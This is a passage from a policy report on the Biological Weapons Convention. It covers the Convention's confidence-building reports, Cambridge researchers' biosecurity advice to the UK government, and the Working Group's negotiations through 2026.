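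The grades would help separate countries that lack money or trained staff from those that make no effort. A country with poor results would get help first. If it stayed at "unsatisfactory" for more than five years despite that help, it could face a closer review and visits. A country that failed to report for several years could lose some cooperation funding. Governments could appeal their grades.

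Zakaria and Naik also come closer than BioRISC to answering question 69. They suggest that analysts working off site could use AI to search satellite images for changes to buildings, or trade and financial records for unusual purchases. Inspectors on site could sequence DNA with hand-held devices or check laboratory records for tampering. States parties would choose among such measures by comparing their cost with how well they deter violations. These are ideas for development, and the paper reports no trials showing that they would expose a hidden weapons programme.

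A more basic problem is that the grades measure whether a country has good biosecurity and reports on it, not whether it is making weapons. A rich state with excellent regulations and a secret weapons programme could earn the top grade, while a poor state with no weapons could come near the bottom. Zakaria and Naik accept that their grades cannot establish a violation, which they say would require investigating an outbreak. But Article I also bans developing and stockpiling weapons, and a well-guarded stockpile may never cause an outbreak. Their second scale rates how ready a country is to detect and deter violations. Using that scale instead and dropping the word "compliance" would be more accurate.

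### What states parties report each year

States parties agreed on confidence-building measures in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", expanded them in 1991 and last revised the forms, lightly, in 2011. By 15 April each year, every state party is supposed to submit six forms about the previous calendar year. They cover:

- laboratories and biological defence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
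- the publication of research
- laws and regulations
- past offensive and defensive weapons programmes
- vaccine production facilities

At most half of states parties submitted a report in any year before 2021. The total reached 106 in 2023 and a record 113, or about three in five states parties, in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) records 108 reports for 2025 by 12 September, so that year probably set a new record. The number of states parties that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Training has probably helped, because the first report takes the most work. Japan has also encouraged newcomers to begin with a single form and add the others later.

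More reports do not amount to verification. Daniel Feakes, head of the Implementation Support Unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" (transcript of the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). His statement is consistent with Kemp and colleagues' complaint that the Convention has no meaningful declarations, even though most of its members now submit forms every year.

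For *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, and many worried about errors and omissions in the forms that governments submit. Several said governments share only what they choose to and are unlikely to volunteer anything incriminating. Other gaps are unintentional, because officials disagree about what counts as biodefence and many do not know which laboratories in their own country they should include. The forms may also miss important work in private companies and in laboratories below the highest level of containment.

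Nobody is responsible for checking the reports. The Implementation Support Unit counts them but has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse them, and it does not translate them. One of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees recalled an estimate that translation would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the Convention's budget. In 2025, governments restricted about 65 per cent of reports to other states parties, so outside researchers could not check those. It can therefore take years to tell a false report from an honest one.

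Governments make little use of their access to each other's reports. Feakes described a poll of about 60 participants at a 2024 workshop for the national officials who deal with the Convention. In the poll, 7 per cent regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59 per cent rarely or never did. The sample was small and not representative, but the participants were the people most likely to read the reports.

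The reports still have some value. Delegates told Shearer and colleagues that filling in the forms helped them find out what their own countries' laboratories were doing. Other governments can also compare a report with scientific papers, satellite images and the previous year's answers. If a laboratory appears in those sources but not in the report, they can ask why under Article V.

Reading the reports together would be an improvement that needs no inspectors or new treaty. In Feakes's poll, 77 per cent of the officials saw value in discussing the reports collectively. The main risk, which some of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees raised, is that governments would take questions as accusations and stop reporting. They recommended keeping any discussion friendly and less formal than an Article V consultation.

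## What did the Cambridge researchers recommend, and what have states parties done?

The researchers at BioRISC and CSER gave most of their policy advice to the British government and Parliament. They meant little of it for states parties as a group, and much of it would have applied equally to a pandemic or a crop disease.

### Evidence to Parliament

BioRISC sent written evidence in 2019 to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers studying emerging diseases and bioweapons. A general election delayed the hearings, and the committee returned to the subject in 2020, after COVID-19 had made it urgent. Its December 2020 report, *Biosecurity and national security*, listed BioRISC among many contributors who had warned about dual-use research and the misuse of new technologies. The report also cited BioRISC in a passage on criminals and hostile states exploiting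 the pandemic. BioRISC's evidence predated COVID-19, so it can only have supported the general point.

The committee briefly noted the Convention's weaknesses in inspection and verification, but its source was Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House. Its main recommendations were domestic: a national centre for biosecurity, a new biological security strategy at least every five years, and an action plan with a timescale, a responsible team and a budget for each main commitment.

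BioRISC's own views are clearer in the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). Catherine Rhodes appeared as BioRISC's witness on 3 February 2021 and criticised the government's 2018 strategy for having only one page on implementation. About a third of the equivalent US strategy covered implementation. She said a detailed plan would let outsiders see what the government should have delivered and when. She also wanted a central unit that people outside government could deal with.

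She also pointed out that export controls were designed for equipment and materials, but biologists increasingly work with data, which they can send abroad without shipping anything. She opposed leaving oversight to a council that covered only synthetic biology, because advances in other fields could matter just as much. Nanotechnology that helps deliver a drug, for example, might also help deliver a weapon. She expected laws against misuse to be hard to enforce and saw more promise in educating scientists, though she recognised that lessons about risk could give a malicious student ideas.

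When the peers asked each witness for one priority, Rhodes chose local health capacity, which would help against many kinds of threat. Asked about international engagement, Cassidy Nelson of Oxford brought up the Convention and suggested that Britain could do more to lead there, including on funding. Rhodes instead talked about COVID-19 vaccines. She feared that countries left without doses would lose trust in Britain and be less willing to cooperate on biosecurity.

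Des Browne, who had helped to set up BioRISC's work, sat on the committee and declared his interest before questioning the witnesses. He pointed out that the board overseeing the 2018 strategy had apparently met twice in two years, and that the ministerial sub-committee it reported to had ceased to exist in July 2019. Because Browne was on the committee, the invitation to Rhodes is weaker evidence of BioRISC's standing in Parliament than it would otherwise be.

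### The 2022 submission

In March 2022, CSER and BioRISC made their joint submission to the Cabinet Office, which was preparing a replacement for the 2018 strategy. Hobson and colleagues proposed a national body to coordinate biological security. The Joint Committee and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already asked for a national centre. The government had turned down the committee's version in March 2021.

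Hobson and colleagues put more weight than these earlier proposals on involving people outside government and on assessing new biotechnology as it develops. They suggested a body with five parts:

- a steering committee to choose priorities and set up working groups
- an administrative office to run the body and publish its reports
- a strategy group to develop policy options and perhaps later monitor how departments carried them out
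- working groups of specialists on particular technologies or foreign policy aims
- an outreach office to organise education and work with universities, companies and civil society

They presented this plan as a starting point for discussion and did not estimate its cost. They also offered to review for the government how British biological security had changed since 2018.

The new body would run regular horizon scans, a method the Cambridge researchers had used 26 times on subjects from conservation to bioengineering. It would also use solution scans and bring together existing evidence on matters such as laboratory safety. BioRISC's researchers had done similar work on managing farmland and wetlands. Hobson and colleagues were recommending their own methods, which they believed substantially improved planning, but they gave no example of a government making a better decision because of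 one.

Hobson and colleagues were more cautious about education. They agreed with a World Health Organization draft framework that many scientists lack basic awareness of how others could misuse their work, but acknowledged that the evidence came from many small projects and that nobody had done a large systematic survey. They favoured teaching in which scientists work through problems themselves. They thought that reaching the many thousands of life scientists in Britain would take far more money than anyone had yet considered.

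Two of the researchers' suggestions concerned the Convention directly. They wanted scientific bodies to hold discussions before the Ninth Review Conference, as the Royal Society of Biology had helped do before the eighth. They also hoped the conference would endorse the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary model for institutions writing codes of conduct for their scientists, and asked for government support in finding ways to apply the guidelines with other countries.

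### What Britain did

The UK government published its new Biological Security Strategy in 2023. Its progress since then appears in the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report, June 2023–June 2025* and the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report, July 2025–July 2026*. Some of the measures resemble what the Cambridge researchers had asked for:

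| Advice | Who gave it | Related government measure |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed implementation plan | Rhodes in 2021, after the Joint Committee in 2020 | An implementation plan accompanied the 2023 strategy, and progress reports followed. |
| A national coordinating body | Hobson and colleagues in 2022, after the Joint Committee and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Named departments lead on each outcome, and ministers have pledged money for a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. |
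| Regular horizon scanning | Hobson and colleagues | A "Biothreats Radar" now supplies real-time data on biological incidents. |
| Biosecurity education for scientists | Hobson and colleagues | One of the strategy's outcomes is a public information campaign. |

The implementation plan is the closest match. The radar differs from a horizon scan because it tracks incidents that are already happening. A public campaign does not replace training for laboratory workers. Hobson and colleagues wanted someone in charge of policy across departments, and a network of centres could improve Britain's facilities without providing that.

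Even a close match would not show that the Cambridge researchers had persuaded anyone. The Joint Committee had called for an implementation plan before Rhodes did, and the pandemic had given ministers their own reasons to act. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose response to the strategy had co-authors from CSER, welcomed a new mechanism for consulting outside experts, but traced the proposal to evidence that Nelson and colleagues had given Parliament in 2019, not to BioRISC's evidence.

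The strategy includes a theme on international leadership, which covers agreements against the spread of weapons. The government's counter-proliferation and arms control centre became responsible for preventing the development and use of biological weapons. Britain has some history of leadership in this area. Klein, Hobson and Sundaram (2023) recount in *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* that a British proposal in 1968 was the first to suggest negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and that the Convention followed from it.

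### After the Ninth Review Conference

Klein and colleagues' report summarises a workshop that CSER held in Cambridge in April 2023, where 19 experts, most of them from Britain, discussed the previous winter's review conference. The list of participants includes Rhodes, who was working elsewhere by then, but shows nobody as affiliated with BioRISC. The report does not set out a BioRISC position.

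The conference met during Russia's war against Ukraine and amid Russian allegations about biological work in Ukraine and the United States. States parties renewed the mandate of the Implementation Support Unit, added a post to it and agreed to keep meeting between review conferences. They could not agree on the customary article-by-article review of the Convention. The most important result was therefore the Working Group, but Klein and colleagues did not see how it would settle questions that the conference had failed to settle.

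The researchers blamed part of the difficulty on the consensus rule, which applies even to keeping the support unit open. Negotiators reach consensus, they wrote, "by deletion, or by deferral". When a disputed passage is deleted, the final document no longer shows that governments disagreed, possibly about the subject that mattered most. Deferring disputes leaves a later meeting with an agenda it cannot finish. The conference did this on a large scale when it gave the Working Group nearly every major dispute about the Convention.

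The participants also worried that delegations lose expertise when diplomats change posts. Governments needed skilled negotiators during the same period for a pandemic treaty and changes to the International Health Regulations.

The researchers thought academics could help by working with diplomats over several years and supplying analysis while governments are still deciding their positions. A review conference is too late to introduce a new proposal, because delegations are busy and have largely settled their positions by then. If states parties could not agree on a formal system of scientific review, outside groups could run horizon scans alongside the Convention and share the results informally. UNIDIR has since held dialogues on scientific advice and practical tools for the Convention, which shows that this kind of work can go ahead without a treaty decision.

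Workshop participants also discussed a drawback of informal advice. Outsiders often meet officials by chance or through people they already know, so a small circle of "usual suspects" can end up shaping policy. Long relationships with diplomats could make this worse, because they are easiest to build for well-known institutions in rich countries. A scan from Cambridge would then reach delegations more easily than one from Lusaka, regardless of quality.

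The workshop also produced strong interest in renewing the 80 questions project, and Klein and colleagues promised news of it in the coming months.

### The Working Group's task

States parties gave the Working Group seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
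- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
- organisation, institutions and finance

The group could consider legally binding measures, but had to avoid harming scientific research or economic development. It would hold fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, and states parties urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. They agreed that the new group would not replace the Ad Hoc Group, which had negotiated the failed protocol, or change its mandate. Governments that still wanted to resume those negotiations could therefore take part in the new group without giving up that position.

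All seven topics go into one report, which the group must adopt by consensus. This lets governments trade concessions, for example by accepting more scrutiny in return for more help with technology. But an objection on one topic can also hold up agreement on the other six.

The group first met in March 2023 to organise its work and began substantive talks that August. Its fifth session, from 2 to 13 December 2024, ended without an agreed set of recommendations. The turnover that worried the workshop's participants also affected the group's leadership. Its first chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flavio Soares Damico, moved to another post, and Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer replaced him in August 2024. A year later, one of the two vice-chairs, from France, also moved to another post and was replaced.

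### The draft of October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Meyer circulated a draft of the BWC Working Group's final report. The draft recommends establishing two mechanisms, one to review science and the other to support cooperation under Article X. The cooperation mechanism would be open to all states parties, as the review conference had intended.

To support cooperation, the draft also proposes national contact points, which would tell the support unit and other governments what help their countries needed. A network of laboratories would share equipment, training and advice on detecting pathogens, and an education network would offer free teaching materials and fellowships. These measures would mostly benefit countries with less developed biotechnology.

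The draft's science provisions would create the review mechanism and have the support unit seek views from experts in different regions and disciplines. Two other items resemble the 2022 submission. The draft would have states parties "welcome" the Tianjin guidelines as one useful model for voluntary use, and it encourages them to use horizon scanning for early warning of technologies that others might misuse.

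Neither item amounts to adopting the Cambridge advice. Hobson and colleagues suggested that a British body run regular scans with outside experts, whereas the draft lets each government decide whether to scan and specifies no method. Many governments and institutions use horizon scanning, so its appearance in a diplomatic text is little evidence of where the idea came from. The Tianjin guidelines also had supporters well beyond Cambridge. Both items are also easy to accept because they impose no obligations.

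Under the proposals on confidence-building measures, the support unit would run a full training programme, and governments that struggle with the forms could submit some of them first and the rest later. States parties would begin reviewing the forms at the Tenth Review Conference and repeat the review every five years, which could bring the first revision since 2011. A new platform would collect lessons from voluntary transparency measures, though the draft makes clear that these measures do not replace verification.

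On compliance, the draft starts from the principle that arms control agreements need verification "satisfactory to all parties concerned". Few governments would object to that principle, but it doesn't specify what verification would satisfy them. Under the consensus rule, the government that is hardest to satisfy can limit how much verification the others get.

### From December 2025 to December 2026

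Adoption of the report was on the agenda for the group's seventh session, from 8 to 12 December 2025, but the group did not finish and the talks continued into 2026. Delegations were still working on a draft at the ninth session in August, where the United States questioned references to legally binding measures. Removing them would be a significant change because they matter to China, Iran and Russia.

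Another session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the Convention still lacked a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and any means of verifying compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). States parties had decided in 2022 to develop the first two but had established neither four years later.

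Guterres argued that AI had made the work more urgent, and warned of a catastrophe "from which the world never recovers" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Khotcholava had argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel, meaning equipment and supplies. BioRISC's members use the word "biosecurity" in a similarly broad sense, although with a wider scope negotiators would have to agree on more.

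The Working Group's time runs out at the end of 2026. If it adopts a report, states parties will consider the report at the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, or at an earlier special conference if enough of them ask for one. The report would contain only recommendations, so the same governments would have to agree again before either mechanism could begin work.
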